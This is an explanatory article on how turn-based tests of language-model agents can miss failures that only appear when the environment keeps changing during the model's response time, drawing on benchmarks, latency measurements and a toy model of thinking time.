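# Do turn-based evaluations miss failures of AI agents that appear only in real time?

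## What does a turn-based test assume, and when does it miss a failure?

An AI agent is a program that pursues a task by acting on something outside itself, such as a web browser, a file system or a video game. Most current agents run on a large language model, the kind of software behind chatbots. *Evolutionary Perspectives on the Evaluation of LLM-Based AI Agents* (Zhu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) says that a chatbot answers the messages people send it, while an agent also browses the web, calls other programs and adapts to what comes back. An agent works in a loop of observing its environment, deciding what to do and acting.

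The model handles only the middle of that loop. The harness handles the rest. It is the code that gathers the observation, passes it to the model and carries out the reply as a key press, a click or a command. *AutoPILOT* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual design, in which each call to the model yields at most one action. *ReLiveGym* (2026) defines an agent as the pair of harness and model. A test score also applies to the pair, because the same model can score quite differently in another harness.

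An agent's response latency is the time from an observation to its response. In *Held While Waiting*, Sreenivasa (2026) ran agents on an Amazon cloud service and measured a median wait of 2.7 seconds for each model reply, after which the agent's own code ran for an estimated 5 to 40 milliseconds. In a turn-based evaluation, also called synchronous or discrete-turn, response latency has no effect on the task because the environment changes only after the agent has acted. In a real-time evaluation, the environment keeps changing while the agent decides. When researchers run the same task both ways, the turn-based condition is the paused clock and the real-time condition is the running clock.

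### The two loops

The difference comes down to a few lines of code. Wen, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments*, and Schneider, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*, each set the two loops out in much the same form, which simplifies to this:

```
SYNCHRONOUS                          REAL-TIME, update interval D

state = start                        state = start
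until the task ends:                 until the task ends:
    show state to agent                  show state to agent
    wait for its action                  let D seconds pass


if no action is ready:


action = default
    state = step(state, action)          state = step(state, action)
```

In the synchronous loop, the environment waits for the agent's action without a time limit. In the real-time loop, it moves on after a fixed interval, and if the agent has not answered by then, the harness applies a default action. Wen and colleagues chose defaults to suit their games. In Snake and in Freeway, a game of crossing a busy road, the player keeps going in the same direction, while in Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game, the player stands idle. A late answer in Snake can run the snake into a wall, but in Overcooked it mostly wastes time.

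Time pressure is how often the environment updates relative to the time the agent needs to decide, so a shorter interval D means more time pressure. If D is longer than the agent's slowest reply, an action is ready at the end of every interval, the default is never used, and each action takes effect in the same state the agent saw when choosing it. The real-time loop then produces the same sequence of states as the synchronous loop. Schneider and colleagues note this limit, which puts turn-based testing at the end of the scale where there is no time pressure.

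Whether a task is turn-based therefore depends on the agent as well as the environment. A game of Snake that moves once every ten seconds is effectively turn-based for a model that always answers within three seconds, but real-time for one that needs nineteen. Even the model's slowest reply must arrive before the next move, so a fast average is not enough.

Objects can still move in a turn-based test. In a turn-based version of Frogger, another road-crossing game, the cars advance one step each time the player acts. But no car moves while the model is computing, so the agent never has to act on a stale observation, one that no longer matches the world when the action takes effect.

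### Where the waiting world came from

The synchronous loop is older than language-model agents and comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns by trial and reward. The field's standard model, the Markov decision process, gives the probability of each next state from the current state and the chosen action, but does not represent how long the choice took. Software toolkits turned this model into a function, usually called "step", which takes an action and immediately returns the new state and the reward. Travnik, Mathewson and colleagues (2018) named three such toolkits, RL-Glue, BURLAP and OpenAI Gym, in *Reactive Reinforcement Learning in Asynchronous Environments*. Nothing happens in the environment between two calls to the function, because none of its code is running. This is an accurate description of chess played without a clock.

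Travnik and colleagues also built a case in which the turn-based assumption fails. SARSA, a standard learning algorithm, chooses its next action, updates what it has learned, and then carries the action out. They swapped the last two steps so that the program acts before it learns. In a synchronous environment the two versions learn the same policy, and they performed the same on a small hallway task. The researchers then ran both on a robot arm that moved towards an egg and had to stop when a person pressed a button, with an artificial delay of 50 milliseconds in the learning step. Over 80 attempts each, with four participants, the standard version failed to stop in time more than four times as often as the reordered one. The experiment was small but clean, since a turn-based test could not have distinguished the two versions.

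Ramstedt and Pal (2019), in *Real-Time Reinforcement Learning*, gave the distinction its mathematics. Write $s_t$ for the state at step $t$, $a_t$ for the action, $\pi$ for the agent's rule for choosing actions and $p$ for the environment's rule for changing state. Both schemes share the environment's rule, $s_{t+1} \sim p(\cdot \mid s_t, a_t)$. They differ in where the action comes from:

$$\text{turn-based: } a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s_t) \qquad\qquad \text{real-time: } a_{t+1} \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s_t, a_t)$$

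In the real-time scheme, the agent has one step to decide, so an action chosen from state $s_t$ takes effect in state $s_{t+1}$. The agent also needs to know $a_t$, the action already under way, because what happens next depends on both $s_t$ and $a_t$. Ramstedt and Pal described two tricks: pausing a simulator while the agent selects an action, or making the selection time negligible.

They also proved that each scheme can express the other. An ordinary turn-based loop reproduces real-time interaction exactly if the state includes the pending action. The step function can therefore represent delay, but someone has to write the delay into the environment, and the usual environments leave it out.

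Ramstedt and Pal's agent always acts one step late. *Delay-Aware Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control* (2020) proposed a general version, the delay-aware Markov decision process, in which an action chosen at time $t$ takes effect at $t+k$ and the state includes the queue of pending actions. *Acting in Delayed Environments with Non-Stationary Markov Policies* (2021) treats Ramstedt and Pal's scheme as the case with a one-step delay. According to *Delay-Aware Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative and Competitive Environments* (2020), late observations and late actions are mathematically the same problem for the agent, because both create a gap between what it currently sees and what it is currently doing.

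The objection predates agents built on large language models, but those agents still use the old loop. Wen and colleagues found that most work on them assumes an environment that changes only when the agent issues an action. The delay is now longer, though. A small control program that answers in milliseconds can often meet the condition of negligible selection time, but a model that needs several seconds can meet it only where the environment changes slowly.

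### Four properties that are easy to confuse

People call agent tests "interactive", "dynamic", "live" or "realistic", but these words don't make clear which of four properties a test has: many turns, continuous time, closed-loop interaction, or access to real systems. A test can have any of these without the others.

A task can take many turns and still fit inside the synchronous loop. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes agents that call tools, modify state and adapt to intermediate results over many turns, all of which can happen within that loop. The clearest example is *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), a set of puzzle games that come without instructions. An agent may need many moves to work out the rules, and every move affects what it sees next, but the state changes only when the agent acts. The designers made the games turn-based to test reasoning rather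 than perception or reflexes.

Those puzzles are also closed-loop, meaning that each decision changes what the agent meets next. An open-loop test scores decisions against material that stays the same whatever the agent does. Either kind of test can run in continuous time. In many benchmarks for models that process live video, the model answers questions while the footage plays, so an answer can come too late but can't cause a crash ten seconds later. *Realtime-Bench* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) points out that these benchmarks don't test whether the timing of a decision affects what happens afterwards.

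Whether a test uses real systems is also separate from whether its environment changes on its own. Zhu and colleagues sort tests of web agents by realism, from invented pages through stored snapshots of real sites to the live internet. A snapshot of a shop may look exactly like the real site even though its prices never change. *ReLiveGym* replays changes recorded in the real world over days or weeks of simulated time. They arrive whether or not the agent is watching, so time runs although no live system is involved. Real systems can also be static. Schneider and colleagues count coding and most computer use as tasks where the environment is naturally static between the agent's actions, though this stops being true when somebody else opens the same file. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a benchmark of whether agents know when not to act, fixes the conditions of each task at the start. It leaves to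 future work cases where conditions change midway, such as when another party cancels a reservation or another process locks a file.

Mixing up the four leads to bad inferences. If an agent passes in the laboratory but fails with customers, the cause may be timing, unfamiliar pages, or the customers themselves.

### What counts as a miss

A turn-based test can miss a failure in three senses, each stronger than the last and each in need of its own comparison.

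In the weakest sense, a turn-based test misses a failure when the same agent scores worse in real time. To show this, a researcher has to run one agent in both settings and keep everything else the same, including the model, harness, tasks, random seeds and budgets. Even careful designs don't fully achieve this. *The World Won't Wait* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2026) fixes the seeds, instructions, legal actions, objectives and budgets, but it changes the timing information the agent sees along with the pace of the game.

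Zhao and colleagues add a control with a benchmark of 120 browser games, split equally among three types. In hostile games, an idle player loses. Benign games keep moving, but without a penalty for idling. In turn-based games, nothing happens until the player acts. They ran OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol in VISTA, an existing harness that carries out one action per model call, and recorded how often the model won.

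| Type of game | Paused clock | Running clock |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile | 56.7% | 16.7% |
| Benign | 55.8% | 37.5% |
| Turn-based | 55.8% | 60.8% |

If the running clock made the games harder for some reason other than lost time, results in the turn-based games should have fallen too. Instead they rose five points, which is well within chance for 120 runs in each cell (the standard error of the difference is about six points, if the runs are independent). The forty-point fall in the hostile games is far larger than chance would explain.

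Comparing a static task with an evolving one is a less precise way to measure the effect of delay. *LiveGeo* (2026), a benchmark of geographic decisions, makes this comparison and replays the same timeline of events for every model. But an evolving task also gives the agent more to notice and revise, so a lower score on it may not be due to delay.

Someone who only wants to choose the better agent can still rely on a turn-based test if real time lowers every agent's score by about the same amount. A change in ranking is a more serious miss, and showing one requires testing at least two agents on matched tasks, both turn-based and in real time. Pan and colleagues found such a change. With the games paused, GPT-6.1 Sol beat Jev, a fast model that picks from predefined choices, in five of six types of game. With the games running, Sol averaged 1.51 points out of 100 and Jev 13.51. Sol took about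 19 seconds per response and Jev about half a second. Both scores are low, and ten test tasks per game type are too few to trust the ranking within any one type, but someone who used the paused results to choose an agent for the running games would have chosen the wrong one.

Agents that score the same on a paused clock can also score differently on a running one. Tang and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash each completed 70% of tasks on a paused clock, but on a running clock Claude Opus 5 completed 14% and Gemini 3.8 Flash 24%. That difference is five tasks out of 50, so it is weaker evidence than a reversal.

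In the strongest sense, a turn-based test misses a failure when the agent makes a type of error in real time that the paused test cannot produce at all. Establishing this takes more than scores. It requires a time-stamped record of the episode and an argument that the synchronous loop rules the error out. One of Tang and colleagues' cases meets that standard. In Gomoku, a board game, Gemini 3.8 Flash had ten seconds per move but spent 12.52 seconds on its first decision because it kept re-checking coordinates, so it ran out of time. This could not happen if the clock were paused while the model computed. Restoring the saved position, pausing the clock and confirming that the same decision now succeeds would provide even stronger evidence.

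Tang and colleagues had a judge agent sort 2,326 failed runs by cause, and it classed 41.0% of them as real-time failures. That figure includes runs in which the agent misjudged whether to act or wait. In one, GPT-6 Astra could see a gap in the road, chose to wait a second and crashed. An agent can make the same mistake in a turn-based test, because the clock pauses while it thinks but runs once it chooses to wait. The category closest to real-time failure in the strict sense is failing to fit the length of its thinking to the time available, which accounts for 19.0% of the failed runs.

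Errors of this type can also leave the success rate unchanged. In Zhao and colleagues' benchmark, a lost game restarts within the same budget, and an episode that ends in a win counts as a success no matter how many ships the agent lost by answering too late.

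## How does delay turn a correct decision into a failure?

An agent can choose the right action for the state it observed, but the action can be wrong by the time it takes effect because the state has changed. How often this happens depends on how long the delay is and what changes during it.

### Response latency and action age

Pan and colleagues record three times for every request to the model. These are the time of the observation, $t_{\text{obs}}$, the time of the response, $t_{\text{resp}}$, and the time at which the harness applies the action, $t_{\text{act}}$. Response latency and action age are then

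$$\text{response latency} = t_{\text{resp}} - t_{\text{obs}} \qquad\qquad \text{action age} = t_{\text{act}} - t_{\text{obs}}$$

Action age is at least as long as response latency. It is longer when a finished response has to wait for the next game tick or for a later time that the agent chose. The outcome depends on action age because the action takes effect in the world as it is at $t_{\text{act}}$.

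Both measures start at the observation, and starting the clock later can hide most of the delay. Barazandeh, Lundell and Lugo-Martinez (2026), in *Late but Valuable*, had Claude Haiku 5.5 decide whether to accept or reject samples in a simulated laboratory. They started the clock in some runs when the program sent the request to the model, and in others when the measurement became available. The model's fast mode took a median of 0.88 seconds to answer, but preparing the requests and spacing them out took a median of 4.6 seconds. When answers were due within 2.1 seconds of the measurement, this preparation and spacing alone made at least 96.5% of them late.

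Latency also depends on how busy the server is. The same researchers ran Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on one graphics processor with a 45-second deadline. When they raised the number of simultaneous requests from 8 to 56, the processor's total output tripled, but each answer was generated about half as fast. In thinking mode, where the model reasons before answering, the share of answers that arrived in time fell from 79.2% to 1.4%.

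A real-time test has to judge each action in the world as it stands when the action lands. Kang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Win Fast or Lose Slow*, write the total reward $r$ in the two settings as

$$\text{turn-based: } r = \sum_t R(a_{t+\Delta_t} \mid c_t) \qquad\qquad \text{real-time: } r = \sum_t R(a_{t+\Delta_t} \mid \mathcal{E}_{t+\Delta_t})$$

Here $c_t$ is everything the agent had seen and done when it began to decide, $\Delta_t$ is the time it spent deciding, and $\mathcal{E}_{t+\Delta_t}$ is the environment at the end of that time. The formula applies when an action takes effect as soon as the agent responds. If the action has to wait, action age should replace $\Delta_t$. *System1-Arena* (2026), a later benchmark, also feeds each model's measured latency into the environment.

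Computer vision researchers reached the same rule earlier. *Towards Streaming Perception* (2020) proposed comparing a program's latest output with the current state of the world instead of the image the program had processed. *Real-time Object Detection for Streaming Perception* (2022) gives an example in which a detector finishes processing frame 1 so late that the benchmark compares its output with the true positions in frame 3. A box drawn perfectly around a moving car in frame 1 can then count as a miss.

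### A fatal left turn in Snake

In Pan and colleagues' version of Snake, the snake moves 1.5 squares per second, so a tick lasts 667 milliseconds. In one recorded game, the snake was heading down at tick 201 and a left turn was safe. The agent chose to turn left, but its response took 824 milliseconds. If the observation coincided with the tick, events ran as follows:

| Time since observation | Event |
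|---|---|
| 0 ms | Tick 201: the agent observes the board, and left is safe |
| 667 ms | Tick 202: no new command has arrived, so the snake moves down one square |
| 824 ms | The response arrives: turn left |
| 1,333 ms | Tick 203: the snake turns left from its new square and hits a fatal decoy |

The response was only 157 milliseconds over the limit, but the snake moved a whole square further before it took effect, because the game advances in whole ticks. The action age was about 1,333 milliseconds, including the final 509 milliseconds that the finished response spent waiting for the next tick. If the clock had been paused, the same response would have turned the snake left from the square where that was safe.

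Most of the fast models that Pan and colleagues tested have a median latency in Snake below one tick, but a median doesn't show how long the slowest responses take. MiMo v2.6 Ultra Speed, a language model marketed for its speed, has a median of 0.55 seconds, but one response in twenty takes at least 1.39 seconds, or more than two ticks. GPT-6.1 Sol has a median of 14 seconds, or 21 ticks.

Delay also led to two other collisions. In Temple, an obstacle-running game, the runner hit a barrier 0.48 seconds after the observation because the jump came too late. In Mario, the character kept moving under its previous command and ran into an enemy while the model was still deciding. No new action had taken effect, so the collision resulted entirely from what happened in the game during the delay.

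### Missed deadlines, stale actions and harmful defaults

When a task has a hard deadline, the system discards a late answer and carries out the default action. In one case from Barazandeh and colleagues, the measurements implied a 99.98% chance that a sample of optical fibre was good. The model's fast mode rejected it anyway, while its thinking mode accepted it. Under a 2.1-second deadline, the acceptance arrived too late and the system rejected the sample by default. Under a 60-second deadline, a new run in thinking mode accepted it in time. The sample's quality didn't change during the delay, so the correct answer failed only because it missed the deadline.

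The system carries out a stale action, but only after the situation has changed. *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch* (Su, Shao and colleagues, 2026) calls a computer agent's action stale if it was valid on the screen the agent observed but is invalid on the screen where it lands. The paper cites an average gap of 6.51 seconds between observing and acting on OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks, which is long enough for a web page to change.

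The default action can also do harm, and how much depends on which default the designer chooses. In the simulated laboratory, rejecting a sample by default can discard a good one but never lets a bad one through. When Barazandeh and colleagues rescored the same answers with acceptance as the default, lateness did far more harm.

One failure can combine these mechanisms. In the Snake game, the default action moved the snake down, and the stale left turn then killed it. Such combinations make failures hard to classify, as the work of Schneider and colleagues shows. They distinguish failure by inaction, where the agent fails because the environment changes before it acts, from failure by action, where the agent reasons wrongly about the current state. They tested versions of a small model, Qwen3-4B, on a Frogger task it had not trained on, and measured time in tokens, the word fragments a model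 produces one at a time.

| How the model learned to play | Update interval | Failed by inaction | Failed by action | Won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn-based games only | 400 tokens | 50.8% | 0.0% | 49.2% |
| Turn-based games only | 50 tokens | 100.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Forced to answer within each interval | 400 tokens | 0.0% | 2.8% | 97.2% |
| Forced to answer within each interval | 50 tokens | 0.0% | 75.8% | 24.2% |

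Forcing the model to answer in time removed failure by inaction, but at the shorter interval the model had too little time to reason and made bad moves instead. The fatal left turn in Snake fits neither category, because the agent did act and its move was correct for the state it saw. Counts like these therefore can't show how many failures came from stale actions.

Riemer, Subbaraj and colleagues (2024), in *Enabling Realtime Reinforcement Learning at Scale with Staggered Asynchronous Inference*, separate the losses mathematically. They measure regret, the shortfall compared with the best possible policy acting at every step, and prove that it splits into three parts:

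$$\text{regret} = \text{regret}_{\text{learning}} + \text{regret}_{\text{inaction}} + \text{regret}_{\text{delay}}$$

Regret from learning also occurs in turn-based environments. Regret from inaction builds up while the default action runs. An agent that needs ten steps for each decision, and makes one decision at a time, takes the default action on nine of every ten steps. Running ten copies of the model, started one step apart, gives an action at every step and removes the regret from inaction. But each action is still based on a state ten steps old, which causes the regret from delay.

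The regret from delay depends on how predictable the environment is. In the worst case, the regret per decision grows at least in proportion to $1 - p^n$, where $n is the number of steps that pass during a decision and $p$ is the probability of the most likely next state in the least predictable situation. With $p = 0.9$ and $n = 10$, $1 - p^n$ is about 0.65. In a deterministic environment, $p = 1$ and the regret is zero however long the agent takes, because the agent can in principle predict the state in which its action will take effect.

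### A toy model of thinking time

A toy model shows how delay can reverse the ranking of two agents. It is an illustration, and its curves and numbers don't come from an experiment. Suppose that the quality of a decision rises with the thinking time $\Delta$ and levels off at 1:

$$Q(\Delta) = 1 - e^{-\Delta/\tau}$$

The constant $\tau$ sets how fast quality improves. Suppose also that the world changes at random, at a constant rate $\lambda$, and that a single change makes the decision worthless. The chance that the decision is still valid after $\Delta$ seconds is then $e^{-\lambda\Delta}$, which is the continuous version of Riemer and colleagues' $p^n$. On a paused clock, only quality counts, so more thinking always helps. On a running clock, the expected value of the decision is

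$$V(\Delta) = \left(1 - e^{-\Delta/\tau}\right) e^{-\lambda\Delta}$$

To find the best thinking time, set the derivative to zero:

$$V'(\Delta) = e^{-\lambda\Delta}\left[\left(\lambda + \tfrac{1}{\tau}\right)e^{-\Delta/\tau} - \lambda\right] = 0$$

The first factor is never zero, so the bracket must be. This gives $e^{\Delta/\tau} = 1 + 1/(\lambda\tau)$, and therefore

$$\Delta^* = \tau \ln\left(1 + \frac{1}{\lambda\tau}\right)$$

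Take $\tau = 5$ seconds and $\lambda = 0.1$ per second, so that a decision stays valid for ten seconds on average.

| Thinking time | Quality (paused clock) | Chance still valid | Value (running clock) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 s | 0.45 | 0.74 | 0.33 |
| 5.5 s (best) | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.38 |
| 19 s | 0.98 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

With the clock paused, the agent that thinks for 19 seconds scores more than twice as much as the 3-second agent, but with the clock running it scores less than half as much. The slower agent would also win on the running clock if decisions stayed valid for more than about 21 seconds on average. When the world changes very fast, the best thinking time approaches $1/\lambda$, the average time a decision stays valid, and barely depends on how fast the agent's decisions improve with thinking.

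Barazandeh and colleagues found a similar pattern when they compared several Claude models on simulated samples, with easy and hard cases weighted equally. With a deadline of 2.1 seconds, Sonnet 5.5 without thinking gained 0.284 points per decision over the default of rejecting every sample. Opus 5.5 with thinking gained only 0.047 because most of its answers were late, though without a deadline its answers were worth 0.454. With deadlines of 4 seconds or more, the best results came from a version of Opus that produces output faster and costs twice as much per token.

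### What the toy model leaves out

The toy model's biggest omission is prediction. It treats every change as unpredictable, but a snake that receives no new command keeps going in the same direction. An agent that knew its response would miss a tick could have checked the left turn from one square further down. Pan and colleagues' harness allows this kind of planning by giving the agent information about its response delay and letting it choose both a direction and the number of ticks to wait before turning. For an agent that plans this way, $\lambda$ should count only the changes it can't foresee.

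The toy model also gives each agent a single thinking time. Real agents spend longer on some decisions than others, and a good answer may be worth most on those slower decisions. To test this, Barazandeh and colleagues collected one thinking-mode answer from Haiku for each of 1,200 simulated samples, allowing up to 60 seconds per answer. They then worked out which answers would have met a 2.1-second deadline and scored each answer by its expected gain over rejecting the sample.

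About 45% of the answers would have arrived in time, with an average gain of 0.051. The late ones had an average gain of 0.251, about five times as much. Multiplying the share of on-time answers by the average gain of all answers predicts 0.073 per decision, but the on-time answers delivered only 0.023. When every answer is valid, as here, the error is

$$\text{predicted} - \text{delivered} = \bar t\,(1 - \bar t)\,(\bar v_{\text{late}} - \bar v_{\text{on time}})$$

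where $\bar t$ is the share of answers that arrive in time and $\bar v$ the average gain in each group. The prediction is exact only if late and on-time answers are worth the same, or if all answers fall into one group.

In this mode the model chooses how much to think, and 96% of the on-time answers involved no thinking, so the deadline removed most of the reasoning that the mode was meant to provide. Some of the error came from differences between the samples, but when the researchers predicted the gain separately within groups of comparable samples, the average prediction was still 0.047, twice the gain delivered. On 300 new samples, late answers were again worth more than on-time ones (0.206 against 0.066). The researchers can't tell from these data whether thinking improved the late answers or whether the model thought longer about cases with more to gain. Either way, an estimate that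 combines average quality with average speed can overstate what a slow agent achieves.

The toy model is also limited by several simplifying assumptions. It gives both agents the same quality curve, although an AI model built for quick decisions may reach good quality much sooner. It assumes that the world changes at random moments. If the world changed only at a known deadline, the agent should think for as long as the deadline allows. The toy model gives a stale action a value of zero, but a stale action can do harm, as the one that ended the game in Snake did. It also treats each decision separately, so it can't produce the oscillation that a series of late corrections can cause.

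### Speed and quality in fighting and trading

Kang and colleagues tested the trade-off in the video game StreetFighter and the trading simulation HFTBench. They used Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters and varied each model's speed by computing with 16-bit, 8-bit or 4-bit numbers. Computing with fewer bits is faster but less accurate. They report that going from 16 bits to 8 barely affects a model's output, while going to 4 often damages it badly. Their method, FPX, measures how much each layer's output changes at 4 bits, then runs the least affected layers at 4 bits and the rest at 8.

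In StreetFighter, two models fight each other. Each receives a text description of the game, including its character's moves and recent actions. Kang and colleagues ran 40 matches per pair of models and rated the models with Elo, the rating system used in chess. The 3-billion-parameter model with FPX came first, with a latency of 195 milliseconds, and the 14-billion-parameter model at 16 bits came last, with a latency of 1,302 milliseconds.

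Answering in less than about 200 milliseconds brought no advantage, because each move takes that long to play out. The 1.5-billion-parameter model at 8 bits answered in 142 milliseconds, but its rating was below zero.

The clearest evidence for the effect of speed comes from matches between the 3-billion-parameter model and its own 16-bit version. Going from 16 bits to 8 cut latency from 349 to 222 milliseconds with little loss of quality, and the 8-bit version won 29 of 40 matches. With 30% of its layers at 4 bits, the model won 32, but the three extra wins could easily be chance. With 60% at 4 bits, it was even faster but won only 5. The 32 wins are a win rate of 80%, which the paper's abstract mistakenly describes as an improvement in win rate of "up to 80%".

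HFTBench replays trading in Nvidia and Amazon shares on 5 August 2024, using second-by-second price data. Each agent starts with $10,000, sees the same information and is scored on its return for the day. When the gap between buying and selling prices exceeds 2%, the simulator calls the models, ranks them by response time and gives faster agents better prices.

| Model size (parameters) | Precision | Latency | Daily return |
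|---|---|---|---|
| 14 billion | FPX (20% of layers at 4 bits) | 713 ms | 26.52% |
| 14 billion | 8 bits | 801 ms | 23.14% |
| 14 billion | 16 bits | 1,302 ms | 17.20% |
| 7 billion | 16 bits | 619 ms | −3.28% |
| 7 billion | FPX (10% of layers at 4 bits) | 386 ms | −7.25% |
| 7 billion | 8 bits | 394 ms | −12.94% |

Quality mattered much more here than in StreetFighter. All three versions of the 7-billion-parameter model in the table answered faster than the three 14-billion-parameter versions, but they lost money. Speed did help the larger model, whose return rose by about six percentage points when it went from 16 bits to 8. FPX added another 3.4 points, bringing the return to 26.52%, although the abstract reports that whole return as the improvement. The larger model's return fell to 12.93% when 40% of its layers were at 4 bits.

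The gain from FPX may be noise. Two versions of the 7-billion-parameter model differ in latency by only 8 milliseconds, yet the less precise one returned 5.7 points more. The results also cover only one day, and Kang and colleagues report whichever FPX setting scored best on that day. They didn't run either test with the clock paused, so the results can't show whether a turn-based test would have ranked the models differently.

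The trading results also depend on the simulator's artificial pricing rule, which reduces an agent's price advantage linearly as its response time grows. Data recorded once a second can't show how prices moved between 713 and 801 milliseconds, so any reward for responding 88 milliseconds sooner comes from the rule. Kang and colleagues note that other traders shrink such price gaps within milliseconds. On a real exchange, all of these agents would probably be too late, and being 88 milliseconds faster might be worth almost nothing.

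## How do researchers build tests in which the world keeps moving?

Researchers building a real-time test have to decide how far the world moves while the model computes. They can let the environment run on an ordinary clock, but then a busy server can change an agent's score. Some researchers instead calculate the delay from the length of the model's answer, or stop the simulation and add the delay afterwards. These methods are easier to repeat, but they leave out part of the delay an agent would face in use.

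### Wall-clock time

In a wall-clock test, the environment runs at its own speed and the harness applies each action when it arrives. Pan and colleagues built their six games this way. They can also pause the games or run them at 1.5 or 2 times normal speed without changing the physics. Fixed seeds reproduce the same level in every run, but response latency can still vary. An action that arrives one tick later than it did in an earlier run is applied to a different game state, and the two runs can diverge from there.

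Even these tests leave some time out. Tang and colleagues advance their environment to account for computation and server time, but not for the time needed to carry out a click. They also delete old history from the prompt in blocks instead of at every step, so that the server can reuse work already done on the unchanged part. That choice would only affect cost in a turn-based test, but in real time it can make the agent act sooner, so the score depends partly on how well engineered the harness is.

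Measuring time by a real clock has the advantage of including delays nobody thought to model, but those delays also make the results hard to repeat. *ARE* (2025), from Meta Superintelligence Labs, describes Agents Research Environments, a platform for building simulated worlds and running agents in them. When Meta's team ran other companies' models in real time, scores fell, largely because the providers limited how often the agents could send requests. The team left those results out as irreproducible.

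### A clock that counts tokens

Wen and colleagues avoid the problem by measuring time in tokens. In the three games of their Real-Time Reasoning Gym, the world moves one step each time the agent has generated a fixed number of tokens, from 32,000 at the lowest time pressure to 4,000 at the highest. They reason that a model produces tokens at a nearly constant rate, so decoding time is the number of tokens multiplied by the time per token.

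Tang and colleagues use the same idea but convert tokens to simulated seconds. If the model generates $n$ tokens before it commits to an action, the action takes effect after

$$\Delta t = \frac{n}{\kappa}, \qquad \kappa = 64 \text{ tokens per simulated second}$$

An answer of 640 tokens, including the model's hidden reasoning, takes ten simulated seconds on any server, and the agent misses the screenshots taken during that time.

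This design is the most repeatable because the same text always produces the same delay. It leaves out any delay that doesn't grow with the length of the answer, such as network travel, queueing, and the time a model takes to read its prompt. It also leaves out differences in speed between models, so a small model and a large one that write equally long answers act at the same moment, even if the small one would be ten times faster in use.

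Researchers disagree about whether this makes models comparable. Wen and colleagues warn that comparisons between models may be unfair because models differ in their design and in how they divide text into tokens. Their gym is for comparing agent designs that use the same model or family of models, mainly DeepSeek's V3 and R1. Tang and colleagues compare six models from several companies at one rate to remove the effect of server speed. That is a reasonable aim, but the resulting score measures how efficiently a model uses tokens and can't show whether it would act in time for a real user. They also had to leave out decision models such as Jev, which don't report token counts, so the comparison lacks some of the fastest agents.

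### Does a six-minute step say anything about fast interaction?

Wen and colleagues checked their clock against real time in two ways. First, they fitted a straight line to the total run time $T$ and the number of generated tokens $N$ across their experiments on DeepSeek's own servers:

$$T = 0.0473\,N + 334.55 \text{ seconds}, \qquad R^2 = 0.9986$$

An $R^2$ of 1 would mean the token count predicts run time perfectly. A high $R^2$ is strong evidence that tokens track time over a whole game, but weaker evidence that they do so for single decisions. Slow and fast responses within a game partly cancel out, and $R^2$ tends to be high when the totals cover a wide range.

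The constant of 334.55 seconds also matters. It equals the time needed to generate about 7,100 tokens, and a clock that counts only tokens leaves it out. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that it consists of equal overheads on 100 model calls, one for each step of a full-length game. Each call then carries 3.3 seconds that the token clock ignores:

| Length of answer | Generation time | Share of the delay the token clock misses |
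|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 378 s | 1% |
| 500 tokens | 24 s | 12% |
| 64 tokens | 3 s | 52% |

For their second check, Wen and colleagues ran the games in wall-clock time with six minutes per step, roughly the time needed for 8,000 tokens. At that pace, a game of 100 steps takes ten hours. AgileThinker, their design that runs a fast and a slow thinking process side by side, still came first in all three games.

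Such slow games can stand in for fast ones only if every part of the delay shrinks in proportion to the step. The argument for accepting them is that time pressure is a ratio, so a six-minute step with long answers might be equivalent to a one-second step with short ones. But fixed overheads don't shrink. A two-second network delay is negligible in a six-minute step, while in Pan and colleagues' Snake it lasts three ticks. The model's reasoning doesn't shrink neatly either. At the fitted rate, one second allows about 21 tokens, which is hardly enough for any reasoning.

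The wall-clock runs therefore support claims about how to divide long reasoning between steps when the world changes every few minutes. They don't show that AgileThinker would keep its lead in a conversation or an ordinary video game.

### Adding the delay afterwards

ARE counts the agent's real generation time but excludes some incidental delays, such as time lost to repeated server errors. When the agent calls its model, the platform stops the simulated clock, measures how long the answer takes, and then moves the clock forward by that amount.

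For example, one task in Gaia2, the benchmark that Meta built on ARE, requires the agent to message colleagues to ask who is ordering a cab, and to order one itself if nobody has replied after three minutes. Suppose a colleague's reply is due 2 minutes 50 seconds after the message, and at 2:40 the agent starts a model call that takes 25 seconds. The clock stops at 2:40 while the model runs, then jumps to 3:05. The reply arrives during the jump, but the agent sees it only at the start of its next step, so the model may already have decided to order a cab that nobody needs.

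If the platform starts from the same state and seed, it repeats the scheduled events exactly. Generation times still vary, because they are measured on the tester's side of the connection and so include delays from the network and server load. The design also assumes that nothing can interrupt a model while it is generating. This doesn't matter for an ordinary agent that calls its model and waits, but a system that cancels a call when a new message arrives would need a different harness.

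To measure the effect of generation time, ARE has a second setting, "instant" mode, in which every action takes one simulated second however long the model computes. In slides for a conference talk on Gaia2, Froger, Andrews and colleagues (2026) describe this as freezing time during inference. Instant mode is close to a paused clock, and every tested model scored higher in it on the same timed tasks. ARE has no published comparison between its simulated delays and real ones, because Meta left out the real-time runs that could have provided one.

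### Audio in ticks of 200 milliseconds

Tests of spoken conversation need a finer clock than one that jumps by 25 seconds, because both people may talk at once and a fraction of a second matters. *τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of customer-service calls, divides the conversation into ticks of 200 milliseconds. In each tick, the agent and a simulated caller send each other exactly 200 milliseconds of audio. If the agent has produced more speech than fits, the harness saves the rest for later ticks. When the caller interrupts, the harness discards the saved speech, which cuts off the agent's unfinished sentence.

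These ticks don't have to run in real time. Commercial voice services timestamp events by their position in the audio, so a tester can send audio faster or slower than real time. The simulated conversation can therefore pause while another language model, GPT-4.1, selects the caller's next action. The harness also releases the transcript of the agent's speech in sync with the audio, so that the simulated caller can't react to a sentence before it is spoken.

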